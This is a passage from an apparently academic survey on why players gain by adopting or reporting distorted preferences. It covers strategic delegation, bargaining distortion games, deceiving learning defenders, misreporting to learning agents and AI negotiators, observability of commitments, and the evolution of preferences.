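### Contributing to a public good

Lecouteux's main illustration is a public good for two players. Each contributes an effort *x*ᵢ, both benefit from the total *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and each bears the cost of its own effort:

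Πᵢ = *ay* + (*b*/2)*y*² − (*c*/2)*x*ᵢ².

Here *a* and *c* are positive and 4*b* is less than *c*. The sign of *b* determines whether further effort becomes more or less valuable as the total grows. It is positive for two villagers clearing a path that is of little use until it is nearly finished. It is negative for two tenants heating a shared hall, where the first few degrees matter most. (With a negative *b*, the benefit stops growing once the total reaches *a*/|*b*|, but the players never contribute that much here.)

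If each player adds σ times the other's payoff to its own, it contributes until (1 + σ)(*a* + *by*) equals its marginal cost, *cx*ᵢ. With equal weights, each contributes

*x* = *a*(1 + σ)/(*c* − 2(1 + σ)*b*).

The slope of each player's reply is (1 + σ)*b*/(*c* − (1 + σ)*b*). Setting σ equal to this slope, as the general formula requires, gives *c*σ = *b*(1 + σ)². Since *c* and the square are positive, σ must have the same sign as *b*. The solution is

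σ = (*c* − 2*b* − √(*c*(*c* − 4*b*)))/(2*b*).

The table works this out for *a* = 10 and *c* = 1.

| | Path (*b* = 0.16) | Hall (*b* = −0.3125) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each with original preferences | 14.7 | 6.2 |
| Payoff of each with original preferences | 255 | 80.5 |
| Weight each adopts on the other's payoff | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Effort of each with adopted preferences | 20.8 | 5.3 |
| Payoff of each with adopted preferences | 339 | 74.7 |

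Each villager works harder because he knows this will encourage the other. Each tenant tries to save effort by becoming someone who won't heat the hall, so that the other will have to. Lecouteux compares this to blackmail. When both tenants do it, the hall is colder and both are worse off. Even the villagers each get much less than the 556 they would get if both cared equally about the two payoffs.

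Lecouteux concludes that when governments design a policy, they should consider which preferences it will encourage people to adopt. He applies this to climate negotiations with a model of two identical countries whose emissions harm both. The harm from each extra unit grows with total emissions, so if one country emits more, the other wants to emit less. Emissions are therefore strategic substitutes, and a government can gain by becoming known as unwilling to cut them.

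In one version, each country gets 100*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ²/2 from its own emissions and loses 0.15625 times the square of total emissions. Each emits 61.5 units if they act independently, but their combined payoff is highest when each emits 44.4. A tax of 27.8 per unit, paid to an international fund, would bring each country down to 44.4 if their preferences stayed fixed. But if they can choose how much weight to give each other's payoff, each adopts a weight of −0.2, as the tenants did, and emits 48.1 even with the tax.

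Lecouteux instead proposes a trade sanction. The country with the laxer rules pays a charge on each unit it emits, and the charge grows with the gap between the two countries' rules. Within limits, the stricter country receives the money. If the stricter country relaxes its rules, the gap narrows and the charge falls, so the other country wants to relax its rules too. This makes the two countries' emissions complements.

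In this example, the sanction rate that leads countries with their original preferences to emit 44.4 each also removes their incentive to influence each other's emissions. When both emit that amount, an extra unit from one country harms the other by exactly as much as the other gains in payments. A short calculation shows that neither can profit from any change in its own preferences. The result assumes that the countries are identical and can't cheat, and Lecouteux doesn't claim to describe the negotiations in detail.

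### Why a small distortion usually pays

In the market with sales bonuses, an owner does better by offering some bonus even if the other owner offers none. Suppose neither firm offers one, and then the first owner adds a small bonus of 1. Her manager sells 34 units instead of 33.3, which would cost her 0.44 if the rival's output stayed the same. But the rival's manager cuts his output from 33.3 to 33, which raises the margin on all 34 of her units and brings her 11.33.

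With a bonus of 0.1, the loss shrinks to a hundredth of what it was, 0.0044, but the gain shrinks only to about a tenth, 1.11. The profit curve is nearly flat at the output that maximises profit, so a small change in either direction barely reduces profit. Economists call this loss second-order because it shrinks with the square of the change. The rival's output is not at the level that would maximise the owner's profit, so she gains from every unit the rival gives up, and this first-order gain shrinks only in proportion to the change.

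Fershtman and Judd make the same point about their contracts. If the rival's manager didn't react, a slight departure from rewarding profit alone would not change the owner's profit at the margin, so the rival manager's reaction determines whether the departure is profitable.

The argument applies beyond firms and bonuses. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player. They conclude that if the types that earn more become more common, a population will not converge on payoff maximisers, because some distorted types will earn more. This undermines the evolutionary argument that economists had often used to justify assuming that people maximise their payoffs.

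The theorem is very general, but it guarantees only that some degree of distortion, possibly a tiny one, benefits a player who changes alone. The useful direction depends on the game. Among contracts that add or deduct an amount for each unit sold, the owner of a quantity-setting firm gains from a small addition and the owner of a price-setting firm from a small deduction. When both owners in the quantity market pursue this benefit, both end up poorer.

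"Almost every game" also doesn't cover every kind of game. Ann, for example, gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma if only she changes her preferences. This would still be true if we altered all the payoffs slightly, because defection would remain dominant. The argument applies only when players can adjust their actions by small amounts and their opponents respond to the adjustment. The opponent must also have some information about the player's preferences, though Heifetz and colleagues show that payoff maximisers need not prevail even when others observe preferences imperfectly.

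### Owners and managers in the laboratory

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the theory with 72 students in Berlin. They used the market above with 60 in place of 100. Half the students played owners and the other half managers, and each owner kept the same manager for 15 "years". At the start of each year, every owner chose between a contract based on profit alone and one with the equilibrium bonus of 12 per unit. All four people in a market saw both contracts, and the managers then chose outputs of 16, 20, 24 or 28 from payoff tables.

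In one version of the experiment, the same two firms met throughout and managers chose outputs four times a year. In the other two versions, firms met a new rival every year, and managers chose outputs four times a year in one and once a year in the other.

Owners offered the bonus in 18, 16 and 27 per cent of cases in the three versions, although in theory every owner should have offered it. In the version with new rivals and four choices a year, no owner offered it during the last five years.

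The managers' behaviour explains why. If only one manager has the bonus, he should produce 28 and the other should respond by producing only 16. On average, managers with the bonus actually produced between 23.9 and 26.3, and those without it produced between 20.6 and 23. The next table compares owners' predicted and actual profits.

| Owner's contract and rival's contract | Theory | Same rival, four choices | New rivals, four choices | New rivals, one choice |
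|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only; profit only | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Bonus; profit only | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Profit only; bonus | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Bonus; bonus | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

Given how the managers behaved, owners earned more on average without the bonus, whatever the rival offered, so the owners' choices were sensible. However, the last row is based on at most six markets in any version.

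Huck and colleagues attribute the managers' resistance to a dislike of earning less than others. If that is right, the contracts determined the managers' salaries but not everything they cared about. The experiment then casts doubt on the theory's assumption that a contract fixes a manager's preferences, more than on its logic. A manager who refuses to give way to an aggressive rival has a utility function that protects his owner, even though she didn't choose it.

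Later experiments gave owners more choice and found more support for the theory. In *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts*, owners could vary the terms of the contract, and they used goals other than profit much more than Huck and colleagues' owners did. They also strongly preferred contracts based on the difference between the two firms' profits to contracts based on profit and revenue. In the market described above, two owners earn 937.5 each with profit-difference contracts and 800 each with profit-and-revenue contracts. The experimenters likewise conclude that owners chose profit-difference contracts because these were better for both of them, and find less support for the idea that owners wanted a strategic commitment.

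Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested both halves of the rule with 180 participants in Tilburg. They derived two games from the same customer demand and described both neutrally. Agents in effect chose quantities in one game and prices in the other. Each principal chose how much her agent's pay would depend on the other principal's earnings, and everyone in a match saw these choices before the agents acted. The table shows each choice as the weight on the other principal's payoff, with the weight on the principal's own payoff set to 1.

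| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that theory predicts | −0.29 | +0.67 |
| Weight at the principals' average choice | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| Best weight given how agents behaved | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Share of choices that were aggressive | 74% | about 60% |

Principals were more aggressive with substitutes than with complements, as the theory predicts, and the difference is statistically significant. But they were aggressive in both games. Potters and Yang suggest that agents who set something like a price already cooperate without special incentives, so their principals don't need to make them friendlier. Earlier experiments without delegation had also found more cooperation when actions were complements.

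The close match for substitutes is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because agents did not behave quite as the theory assumes, and principals would have done best with about half the aggression they chose. The principals' most common choice was the most extreme one available, which paid the agent only for the difference between the two principals' earnings. Some may simply have wanted to beat the other side. That motive could explain why principals were aggressive in both games, but not why they were more aggressive in one of them.

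Fershtman and Judd expected their theory to be more relevant to markets in which firms set prices, because the contracts benefit both owners there. So far, the laboratory evidence suggests that it is less relevant to those markets.

Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret because managers' pay may both affect and respond to how firms compete. Potters and Yang cite a 2006 study by Kedia, which found that executives' pay depended more on sales and less on profit in industries where firms' actions were substitutes. They also cite Bloomfield's 2018 study of executives' contracts. He found that, among industries where firms compete in quantities, pay based on revenue was more common in those with fewer large firms, but only after new rules required companies to disclose executives' pay.

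## Announcing a false utility function to a bargaining rule or an algorithm

An owner gains nothing by just claiming that her manager is aggressive, because her rival can ignore the claim, as Brussels could ignore Athens's bluff. But a false claim can work when a rule turns the players' statements into an outcome. For example, an arbitrator who divides an estate according to what the heirs say they want must rely on their statements, even if each heir knows exactly what the others want.

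In what economists call a distortion game, each player announces a utility function, a rule picks an outcome as if the announcements were true, and the players judge that outcome by their true utilities. Players don't have to act on the functions they announce, so they don't need to change what they want.

### Dividing a sum of money

Suppose Clara and her brother Daniel must agree on how to divide $90,000 or get nothing. Their arbitrator uses the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the division that maximises the product of the siblings' gains in utility over what they would get without an agreement.

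Let *x* be Clara's share, and let her utility be *x*ᵃ and Daniel's (1 − *x*)ᵇ. The exponents describe their attitudes to risk. Someone with an exponent of 1 is indifferent between half the money for certain and a coin toss for all of it. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 would accept as little as a quarter of the money instead of the coin toss, because the square root of a quarter is a half. People with exponents below 1 are risk-averse. Their utility functions are strictly concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

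At the division that maximises *x*ᵃ(1 − *x*)ᵇ, a small transfer from Daniel to Clara raises her utility by the same percentage as it lowers his. This means that *a*/*x* = *b*/(1 − *x*), so Clara's share is

*x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If Clara's true exponent is 0.5 and Daniel's is 1, and both report truthfully, she gets a third of the money ($30,000) and he gets two thirds ($60,000).

Clara can't improve her share by claiming that money means ten times as much to her. That would multiply the product by ten at every division, so the same division would still maximize it. But she can improve her share by claiming to be less risk-averse than she is. If she reports an exponent of 1, she gets $45,000. Her share rises with her reported exponent whatever Daniel reports, so she should report the highest one the arbitrator will accept. If he accepts only concave functions, the highest is 1, so both she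 and Daniel report 1 and split the money equally.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established this result for two risk-averse people dividing a single good. Reporting a linear function is a dominant strategy for both, and it leads to an equal split, which the arbitrator could have ordered without asking for their utility functions. Daniel reported truthfully and has $15,000 less than he would have if Clara had too. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, describes the outcome as biased towards the more risk-averse player, who has more room to lie.

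### Claiming to enjoy risk

Gómez also considers what happens if players may claim to like risk. His players can report any increasing function, and if no compromise fits the two reports, a coin toss decides who gets everything. (Formally, this happens when the set of reported utility pairs is not convex.)

Daniel can now do better by reporting the function 1 − √*x*, where *x* is still Clara's share. He is claiming that three quarters of the money is worth only half as much to him as all of it. Whenever the Nash solution applies, it gives each player at least half the utility they claim they would get from having everything, so any agreement must give Daniel at least $67,500. Clara can get at most $22,500 by agreement, which is worth exactly as much to her as the coin toss, and she gets that amount if she reports her true preferences.

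Any division that both players like at least as much as the coin toss, under their true utilities, can be an equilibrium outcome. These divisions give Clara between $22,500 and $45,000, and a player who can commit to a report first can choose the end of the range they prefer. But if Clara insists on at least 60 per cent and Daniel on at least 80 per cent, the coin decides. This is also an equilibrium, because neither can reach an acceptable agreement by lowering only their own claim, although both would prefer the honest division.

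Gómez argues that the restriction to concave reports makes sense for an arbitrator but not for people who bargain without one. His extension to the second case is less convincing, because Clara can ignore Daniel's report if she knows his true preferences and nothing obliges her to accept a division based on it.

### Several goods and reported trades

When there are several goods, players can also lie about which ones they prefer. Suppose Clara and Daniel are dividing 90 bottles of wine and 90 books. Clara's true utility is *w*^(1/3)*b*^(1/6) and Daniel's is *w*^(1/3)*b*^(2/3), where *w* and *b* are the numbers of bottles and books each person receives. If both are honest, the arbitrator gives Clara 45 bottles and only 18 books, again because she is more risk-averse.

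A competitive market would treat her better. If each started with half of everything and they traded at the going rate, which here is one bottle for one book, Clara would end with 60 bottles and 30 books, and Daniel with the reverse. Economists call this an equal-income competitive allocation. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, any such allocation for the true utilities is an equilibrium outcome when players can misreport. (He adds the constraint that nobody can ask for more of a good than exists.)

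Clara and Daniel reach this outcome by both falsely reporting that they care only about the total number of items. The rule guarantees Daniel half his reported utility, so he gets at least 90 items and Clara gets at most 90, whatever she reports. Of all the lots of 90 items, she likes 60 bottles and 30 books best. The same reasoning applies to Daniel. According to their reports, every division that gives each of them 90 items is equally good, so Sobel's players also announce how to break ties. Lahiri's *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities* (1989) reaches the same conclusion for a rule that selects allocations that are fair according to the reports.

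Lying can thus lead to an attractive outcome here, but players may not reach it. According to Gómez, nobody had described all the equilibria for this case without limiting players to linear reports.

The results are less reassuring for a market that runs on reported preferences. Suppose Clara owns all 90 bottles of wine and Daniel all 90 books, and each would spend half their wealth on wine and half on books at any exchange rate. An auctioneer asks for their preferences and sets the rate at which reported supply equals reported demand. If both report honestly, they swap 45 bottles for 45 books. But Clara can move the rate in her favour by understating her interest in books, much as a monopolist raises the price by selling less.

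Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1979 that, with two traders and two goods, the equilibria fill the region between the traders' true offer curves. A trader's offer curve shows the trade they would want at each exchange rate. In this example, the region contains every trade in which neither gives up more than half of what they own. Clara might give 36 bottles for 9 books, which is a poor deal for her. Or they might swap only 20 bottles for 20 books, which is worse for both than the honest trade. Sicilian and Otani (1982), in *Equilibrium allocations of Walrasian preference games*, extended the result to more goods or more traders. William Thomson found in 1979 that adding more traders of the same two kinds does not shrink the set of equilibrium outcomes, so a larger market alone does not justify assuming that traders report honestly.

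### Feigning payoffs to a leader who is learning

A player can also mislead an algorithm that infers preferences from behavior. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) models a defender who commits to a patrol schedule and an attacker who observes it before choosing a target. The defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, so she tries different schedules, watches his responses, and works out the best schedule against someone who responds that way.

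In their example, one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 if he succeeds at A and 1 if he succeeds at B, and both sides get 0 if the attack fails. If the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, she guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so that the attacker expects 3/4 from either target. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in her favour and attacks A, so she loses 1/4 on average.

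If he instead behaves as if A were also worth only 1 to him, she learns to guard each target half the time. He attacks A and gets 3/2, while her loss doubles to 1/2. Guarding each target half the time is her maxmin strategy, which she could have worked out without knowing anything about him. Gan and colleagues prove that, in security games of this kind, the attacker always has an optimal false report that leads the defender to her maxmin strategy.

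The attacker has to keep up the pretence during the patrols that follow, so his false payoffs are a counterfactual utility function. Here he loses nothing by keeping it up, because attacking A is a best reply under both the true and the false payoffs. The defender can change this by guarding B slightly less than she has learned to. An attacker who values the two targets equally would then attack B, so the impostor must do the same. He gets only about 1/2, whereas he would have got 3/4 by being honest. This countermeasure depends on the attacker never dropping the pretence. If he attacked A instead, he would get 3/2, although he would give himself away.

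*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to a ranger who protects two areas from a poacher, who is equally likely to be either of two types. If the ranger plays her best strategy against whichever type she thinks she faces, the first type can raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by imitating the second, and her average payoff is 0. She does better by publishing a menu that lists a patrol for each type she might observe. Her best menu slightly changes the patrol for the second type so that he attacks a different area. The first type would lose by attacking there too, so he stops imitating the second, and her average payoff rises to about 0.25.

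Feigned payoffs can also help both sides. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader commits first, and the follower has led her to believe that he likes mutual cooperation best. She commits to cooperating, he cooperates to keep up the pretence, and both do better than if both had defected. Ben achieved the same result when Ann moved first by adopting assurance preferences, whereas this follower only acts consistently as if he had them.

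*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can, by faking his payoffs, bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maxmin value. He behaves as if he would answer the commitment he wants from her with the action he wants to play, and would answer commitments that tempt her more in ways that hurt her. He can also compute the best false payoffs efficiently. When players chose their preferences, both were guaranteed at least their maxmin values. Here the follower alone chooses among the possible outcomes, so the leader may get no more than that minimum.

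The follower's advantage depends on how much he loses by pretending. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models this loss in a setting where a regulator pays people to choose a sustainable alternative and learns from their choices how much to offer each of them. Someone who acts as though she had a different profile may change her future offers, but meanwhile she has to make choices that don't suit her.

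### Misreporting to one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that users can often gain by lying to a learning program that acts for them. Each user, such as an advertiser bidding for space online, enters their values or costs into a program, and the programs then play a game against each other many times. Each program minimises regret, which means that in the long run it does about as well as if it had always played the best single action. In the games they analyse, average play approaches the equilibrium of the game with the reported values, but the users judge the result by their true values.

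One of these games is a market in which two firms choose quantities, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to produce. If both users report this cost, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If only one user lies, her best report is a cost of 3/8. Her agent then produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and she earns 1/32. In equilibrium both report 2/5, and each firm produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50.

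The equilibrium is the same as with sales bonuses, since understating the cost by 0.1 has the same effect on an agent as a bonus of 0.1 per unit. But the learning agents respond only to each other's play and never see what the other user reported, whereas the managers in Fershtman and Judd's model had to see each other's contracts.

A firm with a large enough cost advantage can understate its cost so far that its rival's agent stops producing. It then earns at least as much as it would if both firms reported their costs honestly. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would with honest reports.

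In another game, the first user has a dominant action and gets 2 if both users report truthfully. If she greatly overstates the value of one outcome, her agent mixes its actions and her payoff approaches 3.5. Once the other user also adjusts his report, their payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user with a dominant action gains from some misreport whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest equilibrium and the program accepts a wide enough range of reports.

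They also analyse a version of matching pennies in which the first player wins 2 for one of the matches and the second wins 3 for one of the mismatches. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's play keeps the other indifferent between its actions, so the payoffs reported to one agent determine how often the other plays each action. A user can therefore change the opponent's behaviour by lying to her own agent about her payoffs. The table compares the three games.

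| Game | Both users honest | Best result shown for one user lying alone | Equilibrium of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user has a dominant action | 2 for that user | approaches 3.5 for that user | approaches 3 and 4 |
| Two identical firms | 0.028 each | 0.031 for the liar | 0.020 each |
| Altered matching pennies | 0.20 and 0.33 | 0.33 for the first user, or 0.40 for the second | 0.20 and 0.33 |

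In the last game, both users lie in equilibrium and get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this holds for all two-action games in which the players' interests oppose each other in the same way. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if both players mix their actions in the same proportions, as they do in ordinary matching pennies.

The usual advice about bidding in auctions can also reverse when learning agents bid on people's behalf. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves can do no better than bid their true value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders should bid less than their value. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that users of learning agents gain by misreporting their values in the second-price auction, but prefer to report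 truthfully in the first-price one. An auction designer therefore can't assume that rules that make it optimal for people to bid honestly will also make it optimal for them to report honestly to the programs that bid for them.

### Instructions to AI negotiators

People can now instruct negotiating agents in ordinary language. For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 of the company's employees told its AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers became the instructions for agents that traded real goods for them.

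This gives a user more options than Kolumbus and Nisan's users have. A seller who would accept $40 for a lamp could tell her agent that she needs $60, or she could give the true figure and tell the agent to hold out for $60. If the agent follows both kinds of instruction equally well, she has less reason to lie about her values.

Agents don't always follow their instructions. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that several small language models, acting as sellers, often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite being told not to. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. A seller whose agent might reveal her minimum has a practical reason to overstate it to the agent, apart from any effect on how the other side plays. More recent models may be less likely to reveal such limits.

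Even an obedient agent may make little use of the values it has. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested agents that bargained over several issues. The agents could work out what the other side wanted, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, not on the utility weights. If that is typical, a user may gain more by choosing the agent's opening offer than by distorting the weights.

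In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, then matched the agents with different opponents. Results varied systematically with who had written the instructions, often by more than shared information or code could explain. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), attributes part of this variation to "machine fluency", the ability to make an agent pursue one's own objective. A user who lacks this skill may unintentionally give her agent a false utility function, and she has no reason to expect the error to help her.

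## Whether others can see and believe the adopted preferences

In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner gives her manager a sales bonus so that the rival firm's manager will sell less. This works only because the rival's manager has seen the contract. But many firms keep their managers' contracts private, and nobody can directly observe what another person wants. How much a player gains by adopting different preferences therefore depends on observability, meaning how well players can see each other's adopted preferences before they act.

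### Hidden contracts

In that market, an owner who openly offers a bonus of 25 when her rival offers none earns 1,250 instead of 1,111. If she offers the same bonus in secret, the rival's manager keeps selling 33.3 units instead of cutting his sales to 25. Her own manager then sells 45.8 units without that cut to offset them, and she earns only 955.

If neither owner could see the other's contract, they would not both keep paying the equilibrium bonus of 20. An owner who secretly cancelled the bonus would earn 900 instead of 800, because her manager would produce 30 units against the rival's 40. The other owner has the same incentive, which disappears only when neither pays a bonus and they are back at the original equilibrium.

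In any game with simultaneous moves, a hidden change of preferences can alter only the player's own action, because the others act on what they expect. The player therefore does best if its delegate plays a best reply to the others, measured by the player's concrete payoff. If every player arranges this, the actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so Ann and Ben go back to defecting. In Chicken, Athens may still get its favourite outcome, which was already an equilibrium, but secretly hardening its preferences does not help bring it about.

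Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that hidden contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if two conditions are common knowledge. The first is that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard. The second is that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

But Katz thinks that these conditions usually fail, and that a contract written for ordinary reasons may then commit the agent as a side effect. As an invented example, suppose one of the two managers will work hard only for a commission of 6 per unit, and everyone in the trade knows this. The rival can infer the commission without seeing it, so he sells 31.3 units instead of 33.3. The owner earns about 1,170 instead of 1,111, leaving aside the cost of the manager's effort. If the manager worked just as hard without the commission,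 she would earn 9 more by secretly dropping it. But he wouldn't, and the rival knows that.

Players can also learn from experience how to respond to adopted preferences they cannot see, as Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents did. This works because each user fixes her report to her agent at the start. If she could change it after the others had adapted, she would want her agent to play an ordinary best reply, as an owner with a hidden contract would.

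### When the other player sees only that there is a delegate

Katz's result allows every Nash equilibrium of the base game, including those that depend on empty threats. When players move in turn, subgame perfection excludes these equilibria, but a hidden contract can restore one of them. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with a bargaining game. A proposer has $6 and can offer the responder either $1 or $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays for himself accepts either offer, so the proposer offers $1. Threatening to reject $1 would not help the responder, because the proposer knows he would not carry out the threat.

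Now suppose the responder hires a delegate for less than $4 in total, including her wage. A tough contract pays the delegate only if she rejects $1 or accepts $5. A weak contract pays her only if she accepts the offer, whatever it is. If the proposer could read the contract, the responder would choose the tough one, and the proposer would offer $5.

Suppose instead that the proposer can see only that he faces a delegate. If he offers $1, he keeps $5 when the contract is weak and gets nothing when it is tough. If he offers $5, he keeps $1 either way. He therefore prefers to offer $1 if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one fifth. Two kinds of equilibrium are possible. In the first, the proposer expects a tough contract, so the responder hires a delegate on a tough contract and gets the $5. In the second, the proposer assumes that any delegate has a weak contract, so the responder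 doesn't hire one.

Koçkesen and Ok find the second belief unreasonable. A responder who wanted to accept $1 could do so himself, so he has no reason to pay a delegate to do it. A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the delegate has a tough contract. Game theorists call this forward induction: treating a player's earlier choice as evidence of what the player plans to do next. Ben reasoned this way when he inferred Ann's intentions from the half-year of liberty she had given up.

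Their general theorem covers games with perfect information in which one player may hire a delegate. Suppose the base game has a Nash equilibrium in which this player gets more than in the subgame perfect equilibrium, and in which the other player behaves rationally at every stage. If hiring is cheap enough, the player then hires a delegate and gains by it in every equilibrium that passes their test for reasonable beliefs.

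The argument depends on the proposer ruling out other motives for hiring a delegate. People also hire lawyers and agents because they lack time or skill, and a delegate hired for that reason may well have a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok set such motives aside, and also assume that the responder and his delegate can't change the contract once play has begun.

### Seeing almost perfectly

The other player may see the commitment but occasionally misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that even very rare misreadings can eliminate the advantage of moving first if nobody randomises.

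The bakery shows why. The baker gains by acquiring an aversion to selling margarine, because the customer sees the aversion and buys. Now let him judge her preferences from her manner, and let him be right 99 per cent of the time. If he is certain in equilibrium that she has the aversion, he will put any sign to the contrary down to his own error and buy anyway. But then she has no need of the aversion, since without it she can sell him margarine and get 3 instead of 2. So he can't be certain. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is the original one, where she would use margarine and he stays away. (Bagwell's theorem concerns a leader's action. The same reasoning applies here because the baker's preferences fix her action.)

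Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the collapse comes from leaving out mixed strategies. If players may randomise, there is always an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when mistakes are rare. In the bakery, the baker acquires the aversion 99 per cent of the time. A customer who sees signs of it buys. A customer who sees signs of its absence is as likely to have misread one of the many averse bakers as to have correctly read one of the few others. He is therefore indifferent between buying and not buying, and he buys 49 per cent of the time. That makes the baker indifferent between acquiring the aversion and not, and she gets 1.99 on average.

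The next table shows how her payoff in the best equilibrium changes as the customer becomes a worse judge of character.

| How often the customer reads the baker correctly | Baker's payoff in her best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 99% | 1.99 |
| 90% | 1.88 |
| 80% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.50 |
| Less than 75% | 1.00 |

As the customer becomes less accurate, the value of commitment falls gradually until he is right only three times out of four, then drops to zero. Below that level, the baker would do better with margarine even if the customer refused to buy whenever he saw a bad sign.

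The reply answers only part of Bagwell's point. If the customer sees perfectly and has kept his own payoffs, the baker can be sure of a sale. If there is any chance of error, an equilibrium without a sale also exists, because a customer convinced that she uses margarine will dismiss a good sign as a mistake. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the outcome near the Stackelberg one, and some experimental evidence supports their view. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller varied how accurately second movers saw a first mover's choice, and reported in 2000 that experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. However, their subjects committed to actions rather than choosing preferences.

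### Contracts rewritten in secret

A rival who reads a contract correctly may still be wrong to rely on it, because the owner and manager can change it in private. Suppose both owners publish contracts with a bonus of 20, and the second firm's manager relies on them and sells 40 units. The first owner and her manager can then privately cancel the bonus and share the extra 100 that she earns when her manager sells 30. If the rival expects this, the published contract has no more effect than a hidden one.

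In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study whether publicly announced contracts can work as commitments when the parties can secretly change them. Two agents play a game for two principals, and each agent has private information about himself. Each principal publicly announces a contract with his agent, which the two can always rewrite in secret. The announced contract stays in force unless both agree to replace it, so it may still affect what they agree on. Caillaud and colleagues find that announcements can still have commitment value, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how the opponents' actions directly affect each principal.

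Renegotiation did no such damage in Merzoni's model, where it ended before the contracts became common knowledge. The damage comes from changes that the other side can't see. Bloomfield's evidence on the disclosure of executives' pay is consistent with this. But a rival learns only the contract's terms from disclosure, and an owner may also have a private understanding with her manager.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

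People who change their own preferences usually have no contract that proves it to others. Frank argued that feelings show in the face and voice, as when someone blushes, and that a practised liar can't easily produce the same evidence of honesty.

Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, considers how many honest people would survive if recognising them took some effort. Ann and Ben's payoffs illustrate the argument. Suppose people may choose their partners, and anyone can tell a cooperator from a defector by spending time worth 0.6. Cooperators who check deal only with each other and get 2.4. Defectors have to deal with each other and get 1. A cooperator who doesn't check meets another cooperator with probability *h*, the share of cooperators in the population, and gets 3*h* on average.

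Checking is worthwhile if *h*, the share of cooperators, is below 0.8. Cooperators then check, do better than defectors and become more common. Once *h* rises above 0.8, cooperators stop checking because they seldom meet a defector, and defectors start to do better. The population therefore settles at about 80 per cent cooperators, with a minority of defectors who exploit the others' trust.

This assumes that the check works. A mimic, who looks honest but doesn't cooperate, would get 5 from each cooperator who trusted him, and if mimics were common enough, checking would be wasted effort. The economist Joseph Harrington raised an objection about mimics in a 1989 comment on Frank's article. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, credit a similar argument to Larry Samuelson.

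Frank's book argues that signs of emotion can be believed because most people can't control all the muscles that express it. Some of these signs also probably arose for reasons unrelated to communication, so they did not begin as attempts to persuade anyone. Frank's argument doesn't require the signs to be perfectly reliable, since he expects some cheats to survive.

His defence explains why faking an emotion is difficult for people now, but it explains less well why it would stay difficult. Heller and Mohlin quote a reply by Arthur Robson and Samuelson, who point out that evolution shaped the signals and their connection with feelings, as well as the feelings. Animals mimic each other in many ways, and some people make a living by misleading others about their intentions. If a convincing look of honesty is valuable enough, selection should favour those who can produce it.

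### When selection sets the preferences

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari began the formal study of this process in 1992. In their approach, called indirect evolution, individuals inherit or imitate preferences instead of choosing them deliberately, and preferences that bring a higher material payoff become more common. Heller and Mohlin note that nearly all such models assume, explicitly or implicitly, that individuals can at least partly observe each other's preferences.

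In a 2007 model by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, each individual sees the opponent's preferences with an adjustable probability *p* and otherwise knows only how common each type is. Any preferences may appear by mutation. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) describes and extends the model.

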